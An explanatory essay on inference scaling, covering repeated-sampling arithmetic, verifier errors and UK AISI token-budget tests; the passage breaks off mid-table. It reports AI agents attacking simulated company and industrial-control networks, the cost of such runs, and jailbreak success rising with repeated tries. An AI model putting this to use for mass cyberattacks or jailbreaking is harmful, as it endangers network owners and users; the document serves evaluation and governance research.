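# What running AI at massive scale makes possible without better models

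## What more copies can add to a fixed model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. Developers make a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as their machines allow. The model's benefits and harms depend on how capable it is, how many copies run, how long they run, and what they work on. Public discussion mostly concerns capability, but the number of copies can grow a great deal without any change to the model.

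### Making a model and running it

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, until its outputs fit a very large body of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and each copy has every ability of the original.

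Running a finished model is called inference, and the computing it takes is inference compute, as distinct from the training compute that went into making the model. An instance is one running copy working on one task. The chips that trained a model can run it afterwards, and the philosopher Toby Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that they could run "millions" of copies. But Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if each copy needs a hundred times more computing to do its job, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many.

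The usual measure of this work is the token, the unit in which models read and write text and in which companies price it. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees, so a one-line answer may take thousands of tokens. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, the research group Epoch AI made a rough estimate of about 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that the models of 2025 could do. It divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's models could process in a day by the number that a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing.

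An agent is an instance that works in steps and uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to reach a goal. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools, divides up the work and checks results. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the scaffold as every part of the agent that is fixed code and not model output. Whoever runs an agent normally sets a token budget, the most tokens it may use on one attempt.

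A large compute budget can go into one long attempt or several short ones. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a long attempt leaves room to explore and fix mistakes, while several short ones raise the chance that at least one goes well. Only the short attempts are "more copies" in the strict sense, though both approaches use extra inference compute on an unchanged model.

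Who can run the copies depends on who holds the model's weights. If a company keeps them private, customers use the model through the company's servers, where the company can count runs and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where nobody can do either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks in mid-2026.

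### Five uses of quantity

Someone with one model and plenty of computing can use the copies in five ways:

- Many tries at one task. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model attempt real software repairs, and it solved 15.9% of them with one try each and 56% with 250.
- Many targets. An agent tests each of 10,000 company websites for the same weak login page.
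- Many voices. One operator posts through 5,000 social media accounts, each with its own invented biography.
- Many training examples. A model answers a million practice problems, and a developer keeps the correct answers to train the next model.
- Many workers on one project. A hundred agents each rewrite one part of a large program.

What counts as success depends on how the copies are used. With many tries at one task, one good result is enough, and the failures cost only money. With many targets, the successes add up, and the key figure is the cost per target, meaning the average price of running an agent once against one target, whether or not it succeeds. At $2 a target and one success in 500, each success costs $1,000, and whether that is worth paying depends on the value of a success. With many voices, there is no single moment of success, because the effect is on what an audience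 comes to believe. A hundred workers on one program have to produce parts that fit together, unlike a hundred tries at the same task.

Writing training examples is also unusual because the large volume of output is used to change a model. Synthetic data is material written by a model rather than collected from people. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can quickly spread abilities to other developers, even from models whose weights are private.

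### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose one try at a task succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then N tries all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p = 0.1% on each try, ten tries give it about a 1% chance of at least one success. A thousand tries give about 63%, and 2,300 give about 90%. For any small p, 1/p tries give roughly 63%, and 2.3 times as many give 90%. Early tries each add almost p to the chance, but later ones add less because an earlier try is more likely to have succeeded already.

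With p = 0, the formula gives zero for every N, so a model that cannot do the task at all gains nothing from more copies. p is almost never exactly zero, and Brown and colleagues observe that a model which gives every possible text some probability would solve everything with unlimited tries. In practice, though, a p of one in a trillion is effectively zero. Brown and colleagues also gave a family of small, early models called Pythia 10,000 tries at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved a single one. This shows that p was very small, though not necessarily zero, because on any problem where p was even 0.03%, 10,000 tries would have produced a success with about 95% probability.

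Averaging the formula over a set of tasks gives coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one of N attempts, also written as pass@N. Real coverage is usually lower than the average p suggests because tasks differ in difficulty. In one case from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts, but the measured figure is 61%.

Differences in difficulty also affect which problem should get the next try. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with eight coding problems and 120 tries to share among them. Retrying each problem until it is solved uses up the remaining tries on the third problem and never reaches the other five. Their alternative gives each unsolved problem one try in turn. They prove that this rotation solves more problems on average, whatever the mix of difficulties, because each failure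 is evidence that a problem is hard. Extra tries therefore help someone who will take any successes from a long list more than someone who needs one particular task done.

### Picking out the success

If each try has a chance p = 0.1% of being right, a thousand tries yield, on average, one right answer and 999 wrong ones. Picking one of them at random gives a right answer 0.1% of the time, the same as running the model once. The extra copies help only with a verifier, meaning a test, program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Iyengar writes the chance of submitting a right answer as the chance that the tries include one multiplied by the chance that the verifier picks it. More copies raise the first factor but do not directly improve the second.

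Automatic verifiers take the least effort to use. Meir and colleagues give the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are close together. A model wrote a version that compares only neighbouring numbers. It passed three test lists but failed a fourth, containing 1, 5 and 1.2, because the two close numbers are not next to each other. A computer can run four such tests on a thousand candidate programs in very little time. But with only the first three lists, the verifier would have accepted the faulty program, an error called a false positive.

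If a person, rather than tests, has to judge the candidates, a thousand candidates at five minutes each take 83 hours, about two working weeks. Doubling the number of copies doubles the reading, so the judge's time becomes the limit, and cheaper chips do not help much.

Even a small verifier error rate matters when right answers are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones. From the thousand tries above, it accepts about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so an answer picked from the accepted pile is right about one time in eleven. More tries don't change this ratio, because the numbers of right and wrong answers grow in proportion. Iyengar derives this ceiling in general form. To be right nine times in ten at p = 0.1%, the verifier can accept only about one wrong answer in 10,000. The check must be stricter when the model succeeds less often, which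 is a problem for any plan to replace a strong model with many runs of a weak one.

Using AI models as judges avoids the human bottleneck, but their mistakes overlap. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges, so a panel is a much weaker safeguard than it looks. This can leave many right answers unselected. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the tries per problem from 8 to 16 on a hard set raised the share of problems with at least one correct try from 60% to 69%, but the share with the right answer finally selected stayed at about 38%. Long tasks add a further difficulty because a verifier that can judge finished work may be no use for choosing among half-finished attempts, a problem that *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out formally.

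In some uses of many copies, the result of each attempt is easy to check. An attacker who tries a stolen password, for example, learns at once whether it opens the account. Someone who writes a persuasive post gets no such signal, or only a slow and noisy one.

### Separating quantity from quality

When a large run produces something striking, the credit could belong to the number of runs or to the model, and two comparisons help to divide it. One keeps the model fixed and gives it more runs. The other keeps the number of runs fixed, along with the token budget for each, and swaps in a better model. In terms of the formula, the first raises N and the second raises p:

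| Chance that one run succeeds | 1 run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 2,300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 90% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first comparison moves along a row, adding runs of the same model, and the second moves down a column, switching to a better model. A model ten times as likely to succeed on each run needs about a tenth as many runs for the same 63% chance of at least one success, so while p is small, more runs and a better model are nearly interchangeable, and the choice between them depends on price. The exception is the top row, where p is zero and only a better model can help.

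In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) made similar versions of both comparisons in one experiment, but they varied the tokens per attempt, whereas the table varies the number of runs. They tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all with the same scaffold and range of token budgets. On several benchmarks, the same model scored higher with more tokens, and newer models also solved tasks that older ones had not.

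Gains from better training can't always be separated from gains from using more computation to run a model. In Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, a model trained to reason at length beat its presumed predecessor by 34 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems. Ord attributes 6 of those points to better answers at equal length and 28 to longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens. But he acknowledges that the extra tokens were useful only because training had taught the model to use them. These models are now old, and the proportions may have changed.

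Many reported figures come with neither comparison. Casper and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They attribute the increase to the models' capabilities, and they may well be right. But the number would also rise if people ran more agents over more code, so the percentage alone is not enough to identify the cause.

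The distinction matters in practice because many rules and release decisions are based on the model. Several laws single out models by their training compute, and developers and governments often judge a new model by its score on a test with a fixed budget. AISI warns that a test which stops the model too early can understate what it would achieve for real users who spend more. When computing gets cheaper, users can run the same model more times, but there is no new model to review. An evaluator who allows ten tries at a task with p = 0.1% has a 99% chance of seeing no success, and may reasonably report that the model cannot do it. A user who can afford 2,300 tries, and can check the results, has a 90% chance of getting it done.

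## Repeated tries by weaker models

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a model that fails a task may succeed on another run. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for competitive programming, was still improving at a million tries per problem. In 2024 Brown and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tries on several kinds of task and released their data, which many later papers on the subject reanalyse.

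### The 2024 experiment

The experiment covered five sets of tasks: school-level math word problems, harder competition problems (MATH), theorems to prove in Lean (a language whose proofs a computer can check), competitive programming problems (CodeContests), and 300 issues from real software projects (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four sets, two Llama-3 models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, made 10,000 independent tries at each problem. Each try at SWE-bench Lite is a whole session of reading and editing code, so the researchers stopped at 250 tries per issue, all by an open-weight Chinese model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

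On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one try and 56% with 250. The best single-try system of the day, which combined GPT-4o from OpenAI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, solved 43%. On the other four sets, the Llama models with many tries also overtook GPT-4o with one. Some very weak models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one try to 7.1% with 10,000.

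Even a few tries could let a weaker model solve more issues than stronger ones for less money. With the same scaffold, five tries per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one try per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a fixed amount of computing, whether a smaller model did better depended on the benchmark. The small Llama model covered more of MATH than the large one, but the large one nearly always did better on CodeContests.

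The comparison between 56% and 43% somewhat favors the weaker model. The stronger system had to submit one repair per issue, whereas the DeepSeek model got credit if any of its 250 repairs passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug report usually has no such tests. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests also gave different results on the same repair, which made a lucky pass more likely over 250 tries. Brown and colleagues found similar results after removing those issues.

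### Why coverage rises so slowly

When tries at a single task are independent, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially. If each try has a 1% chance of success, every 69 further tries halve the chance of failure. Across a whole set of tasks, the share left unsolved usually falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of tries per task and α is a constant. Each halving of that share then requires multiplying N by a fixed factor rather than adding a fixed number of tries.

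The two patterns are compatible because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose 55% of the tasks in a set have p = 10%, 25% have p = 1%, 11% have p = 0.1%, and so on, with each group 45% as large as the one before. Tens of tries solve nearly all of the first group, leaving about 45% of the set unsolved. Hundreds of tries solve the second group too, leaving about 20%, and thousands solve the third, leaving 9%. Failures fall exponentially within each group, but across the whole set every tenfold increase in tries leaves 45% of the earlier failures, which is a power law with α of about 0.35.

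The general derivation replaces the groups with a smooth spread of difficulty. The unsolved share after N tries is the average of (1 − p)^N over all tasks. When N is large, (1 − p)^N is close to 1 for tasks with p far below 1/N and close to 0 for tasks with p far above it, so the unsolved tasks are essentially those with p below about 1/N. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1), the share of tasks with p below 1/N is proportional to (1/N)^α, which is the power law. The very hard tasks determine the exponent because the easy ones are almost all solved within the first few tries.

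*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted such a spread to the 2024 data and found a typical exponent of about 0.35. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that failures on each problem fall exponentially. It also proved that, under mild conditions, a problem set that follows a power law overall must have this tail of very hard problems. In tests of jailbreaking, which means wording a forbidden request so that a model complies, one Llama model complied with every request within the allowed tries. It had no tail of very hard requests, and the attackers' success rate rose faster than any power law, which supports the explanation.

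At α = 0.35, halving the failures takes about 7.2 times as many tries (2^(1/0.35)). The table compares one task at p = 1% with a set of tasks, 40% of which remain unsolved after 100 tries each.

| Chance or share of failure | Tries at one task with p = 1% | Tries per task over a set with α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91 | 100 |
| 20% | 160 | 725 |
| 10% | 229 | 5,250 |
| 5% | 298 | 38,000 |
| 2.5% | 367 | 276,000 |

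Each halving in the right-hand column takes about six times as many tries as all the earlier ones combined. Getting the easiest half of a long list takes relatively few tries, but getting the last few percent may take more than anyone could realistically run.

An exponent below 1 also explains why rotating through the unsolved tasks takes so many fewer tries than finishing each one in turn. In the idealised model, the average number of tries to solve a random task is infinite, because a few nearly impossible tasks dominate the average. Meir and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for a later Llama model on short programming tasks. They also replayed the DeepSeek tries at SWE-bench Lite in rotation and reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer tries.

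### Tasks out of reach and mistakes that repeat

Sets of tasks often include some that a model never solves. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that coverage then levels off at the share of tasks the model can solve, whereas a power law implies that enough tries will solve them all. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, Iyengar found 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had solved. Those issues may be too difficult, or their tests may reject correct fixes. In another benchmark, CodeContests, Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions listed as correct.

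Adding a different model helps only if it succeeds where the first one fails. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B mostly struggled with the same MATH problems. If their failures had been unrelated, splitting the tries between them would have raised coverage by about 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

When nobody can check the answers, tries that repeat the same mistake cause a different problem. A common substitute for checking is a vote, which returns the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. A single try is right 20% of the time. A vote over 100 tries is right less than 10% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 is almost never right, even though the right answer is almost certainly among the tries.

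Voting therefore can't score higher than the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right, a limit Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. They measured it with a very small Llama model that made 256 tries at each of 500 mathematics problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but voting chose it for only 45%, and that share hardly changed after 64 tries. In the 2024 experiment, reward models, which are trained to score answers, did little better than voting. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 tries raised the small Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best method of choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

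The evidence suggests that the coverage curves get their shape from differences in difficulty between problems rather than from correlation between tries. Levi showed that a statistical model with correlated tries fits the curves about as well as one with varied difficulty. But when Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of the same small model, its success rate on each problem barely changed beyond what chance would produce. Each try is therefore close to independent, but the model's tendencies on each problem stay the same, so if it tends to give a wrong answer, more tries will keep producing that answer.

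Their paper also describes a "correlation ceiling", which limits how well repeated tries measure a model's average score. Tries at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, depending on its difficulty, so 10,000 tries at one problem measure the average about as well as two tries at separate problems. An evaluator should therefore add problems rather than tries. The ceiling does not limit someone searching for one right answer that they can recognise.

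### When tests accept wrong answers

Tests can pick out a rare right answer that a vote would miss, but they can also pass wrong ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has an original version with few tests and an extended version with many more. They retried a range of models until a program passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check whether it was correct. One faulty program was supposed to keep the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

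Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were wrong more often. More tries do not raise the share of a model's passing programs that are correct. If that share is lower for a weak model than a strong model's accuracy on one try, the weak model can never catch up, however many tries it gets. In many cases, the weaker models could not match a single call to GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

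Weak models write far more wrong programs than strong ones, but each wrong program is less likely to pass the tests. Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, presumably because the stronger model's errors are subtler. If a weak model is right on 10% of tries and a strong one on 85%, then at those acceptance rates about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's.

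For a task on which a model succeeds with probability p, and tests that pass every right program and a share f of wrong ones, the chance that a passing program is right is:

**p / (p + f(1 − p))**

Stroebl and colleagues give figures for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks are easy for it (p = 87%) and 42% are hard (p = 13%), and the tests pass 25% of its wrong programs (f = 25%). By the formula, a passing program is right 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% of the time on hard ones. Retrying until something passes therefore gives a right program for 72% of all tasks and a wrong one for the rest. A model that is right 75% of the time on its first try beats this Llama model, however many tries the Llama model gets. Better tests would help more than further tries, since cutting f to 5% would raise the 72% to 89%.

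The same figures show how the later tries go bad:

| Try | Tasks that get a right program | Tasks that get a wrong program | Tasks still without a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| All later tries | 4.4% | 7.3% | 0% |

The first two tries solve most of the easy tasks, and on the hard ones a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two tries, even if computing is free. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, one try is best, and at ten times the harm it is better not to use the model at all. In the real runs, with harm set at four times the benefit, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models plotted.

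Random errors by the verifier also remove much of the gain from repeated tries. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test of a small model on 512 school mathematics questions, with 32 tries at each. The model was right 20.9% of the time on one try. With 32 tries, its success rate was 77.2% with a perfect verifier, 53.1% when 10% of the verdicts were reversed at random, and 28.7% when 30% were reversed. A verifier that checked only the format of the answers was no better than choosing at random.

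### Dividing compute between trying and checking

Trying and checking both use computing, so someone with a fixed amount of it has to divide it between them. Iyengar compared simple rules, such as always using the strongest model or always asking more judges, and found that each fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best division in at least one case. A method that first measured the models and the verifier on a small set of tasks with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best division in every case.

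Extra checks help when the checker's mistakes vary from one check to the next. On a set of graduate-level science questions, taking the majority of nine AI verdicts on each answer, instead of one verdict, added 4.8 points at 64 tries. It added nothing on the mathematics problems mentioned earlier, where most of the judges often accept the same wrong answer. There, going from one verdict to nine multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by slightly more than that of right answers. Iyengar proves that more votes lower the best achievable accuracy exactly when the acceptance rate of wrong answers grows by the larger factor.

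Checking can also do harm when there is only one attempt to check. When each software issue got a single try, discarding the repairs that an AI judge rated doubtful cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded repairs were good and there were no others to use.

A good selector can still recover most of what repeated tries find. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2026, solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one try. Eight tries included a correct repair for 79.0% of the issues, and a system of AI critics and head-to-head comparisons submitted a correct one for 76.4%. Each comparison does not have to be very accurate if it can be repeated independently. A judge that prefers the better of two repairs 59% of the time would be right about 95% of the time after 80 independent votes. Votes by the same judge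 are rarely that independent, so giving it more information may be a better use of money than more votes. On a fixed set of tries from another model, a judge recovered 40% of the possible gain when it saw more of the surrounding code, up from 24%.

Other 2026 results also count against simply adding more checking. *Mid-Harness* (2026) reports that sampling five judgements per comparison instead of one, at five times the output, lowered an agent's success on command-line tasks from 57.1% to 53.4%. With only 98 tasks, that drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), having one model review another's answer cost more than 2.5 times as much as using the stronger model alone and gave slightly worse results on average. Choosing between the two models' answers cost 1.9 times as much and gained 1.2 points.

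### When many weak runs can replace one strong run

Suppose a strong model succeeds at a task 90% of the time on one run. To replace it, a weaker model needs enough tries to reach 90%, a low enough price for each try and its check, and a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers. All three requirements depend on p, the weak model's chance of success per try:

| Weak model's p | Tries needed with a perfect verifier | Highest price of a try and its check, as a share of the strong run | Most wrong answers the verifier may accept |
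|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1/4 | 11% |
| 10% | 22 | 1/22 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 230 | 1/230 | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 1/2,300 | 0.011% |

The last column assumes unlimited tries, so the verifier must be even stricter with the number of tries shown. At the 2024 prices, one try by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software issue cost as much as 24 tries by the DeepSeek model, which is just enough for the second row if checking is free. The lower rows require a very cheap model and a verifier almost as strict as a proof checker, which accepts no wrong proofs. Replacing a strong model with repeated tries by a weak one is therefore most realistic when the weak model can already do the task some of the time and the strong model is mainly more reliable.

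Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, found such cases within one family of models, Qwen2.5-Coder. They gave a model with 7 billion weights eight tries at each task in four sets of programming tasks, used some of the tests to choose a program, and kept the rest for grading. The smaller model nearly tied with one try by a 32-billion model on one set (77.8% against 77.9%) and beat it on the other three, once by less than half a point. It also needed about a quarter of the memory, ran 1.3 to 5.9 times faster and used less energy. A model with 3 billion weights did worse than the 32-billion model on two of the sets, solving 19.8% against 27.1% on the harder one.

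Eight tries can take less time than one because a chip producing a single answer spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve many answers at once. By a simple estimate in the paper, a current Nvidia chip could work on nearly 300 answers in parallel before arithmetic became the bottleneck. A machine with one user has this spare capacity, but a company whose chips already serve hundreds of customers at once has little of it left, so eight tries cost it closer to eight times as much as one.

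The strong model in this comparison had only one try and no help from the tests. Stronger models also gain from retries: with eight tries, a 14-billion-parameter model matched or beat the 7-billion one on all four sets. For a long list of checkable tasks, Meir and colleagues recommend running the cheap model on every task first, then the expensive one on only those still unsolved.

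## Raising the token budget in UK government tests

Extra computing can also allow longer attempts instead of more of them. AISI has measured the effect of longer attempts, mainly on computer security tasks, where success is easy to check. It has tested both giving a model more tokens and switching to newer models while keeping the number of tokens fixed.

### A simulated attack on a company network

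AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with a connection to the network and has to take over the network, which requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI first estimated that this would take a human expert 14 hours, and later raised the estimate to 20. Nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

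*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill to get this gain. The newest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives its average at 100 million tokens as 16 steps, close to the 15.6 that a 59% gain would produce. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of steps, a little under two for Opus 4.6.

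The other comparison keeps the budget at 10 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6, from eighteen months later, averaged nearly six times as many. That is a gain of about eight steps, compared with about six from a tenfold increase in tokens.

Steps are a poor unit for comparing those two numbers. The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours, so more than half the work lies in the last ten steps. Six steps gained late in the attack may be worth more than eight gained near the start. A larger model also does more arithmetic for each token, so equal token budgets don't mean equal computing. The 59% gain was the largest, not a typical one. AISI ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, and the news site The Decoder reports that the model's curve had flattened early, so ten times the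 budget might have added almost nothing.

### Newer models with the same 100 million tokens

Later tests kept the limit of 100 million tokens and changed the model:

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, Chinese) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| Best US models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

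Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten runs each, this difference could easily be chance. The figures for Kimi K3 and the best US models come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

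On a second network, which simulates an industrial control system, the best models in the March study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete that attack with 100 million tokens, but the newer version did so in 3 of 10 runs. A few tries with the better model would probably be enough to complete an attack that previously had no observed successes.

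Repeated runs would also help the models that rarely finish. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is 10%, it would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one takeover, while a model that succeeds 60% of the time would need three. On a real network, though, a failed run might alert the defenders, who could then block later runs.

An older model could in principle match a newer one with a larger token budget, but the runs would be expensive. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from ten times the tokens, and the first Mythos Preview was six steps ahead of it at 100 million tokens. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens per run to match Mythos Preview, and about ten billion to match the best models of July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a price of roughly $85 per 100 million tokens, at which those runs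 would cost about $850 and $8,500.

The trend may not continue, because weaker models stall. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI could not tell whether such models lacked the security skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost only $1.19 per run, so the price of one Opus run would pay for about 70 of its runs, but those runs would not take over the network if they all stalled at the same step. The cheaper model does save money on tasks it can solve reliably. On tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus.

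### How long an attempt has to be

AISI also has a suite of shorter security tasks in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. It ran some of them with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while the AI security company Irregular ran its own tasks for up to 1,000 turns. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at that limit cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. Irregular's runs averaged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. A determined user could easily afford one such run, but an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several attempts at each.

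Irregular proposes choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Each success is expensive when the budget is very small, because almost every attempt stops too soon, and when it is very large, much of the money goes to attempts that went wrong early. Both organisations found that the cost per success on their difficult tasks was lowest between these extremes.

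Whether to run one long attempt or many short ones depends on why the short ones fail. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is enough for 25 short attempts. If each short attempt has an independent 5% chance at the same task, 25 of them have a 72% chance of at least one success. But the 5% may be an average over a few tasks that the model always solves and many that it cannot finish in 2 million tokens. In that case, 25 short attempts per task still solve only 5% of the tasks.

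The evidence suggests that long tasks are often of the second kind. AISI identified the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 78 security tasks and 211 software tasks. That minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a thousand separate runs of a million tokens each would probably all have failed.

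The token budget affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI estimates that the best models' horizon at 80% reliability rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours as of May 2026. The horizon grew only sevenfold with 20 times as many tokens. If models failed only because they ran out of tokens, it should have grown closer to 20-fold, so they must also fail in ways that a larger budget does not fix.

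### Gains and flat results on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge. For five benchmarks, they measured the average gain from raising the budget beyond the largest that published evaluations typically allow:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Increase | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
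| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, where the gains were small but the typical budgets were already large. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%, according to AISI. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and 11.7 points is less than one and a half of them.

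The medical benchmark is the clearest case in which a larger budget did not help. Giving the models more than 600 times as many tokens changed their results very little, and all six levelled off within the typical budget. One reason may be that the models had no tools on this benchmark and could not test medical advice as they could test a program by running it. McFadyen and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the scaffold or the AI judge that graded the answers against doctors' criteria.

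Letting the models submit several answers and counting the best one raised the HealthBench score by about 14 points. But the models often moved from a good answer to a worse one, so a patient who read only the last answer would not get that benefit. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, and 9 points without that feedback.

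### Why newer models gain more

A simple calculation shows how a larger budget and a better model can multiply each other's effects. Suppose that at each step of a long task, an agent has some chance of getting permanently stuck, and that the budget limits how many steps it can take.

| Chance of getting stuck at each step | Average steps completed, budget for 10 | Average steps completed, budget for 100 |
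|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 2% | 9.0 | 42.5 |

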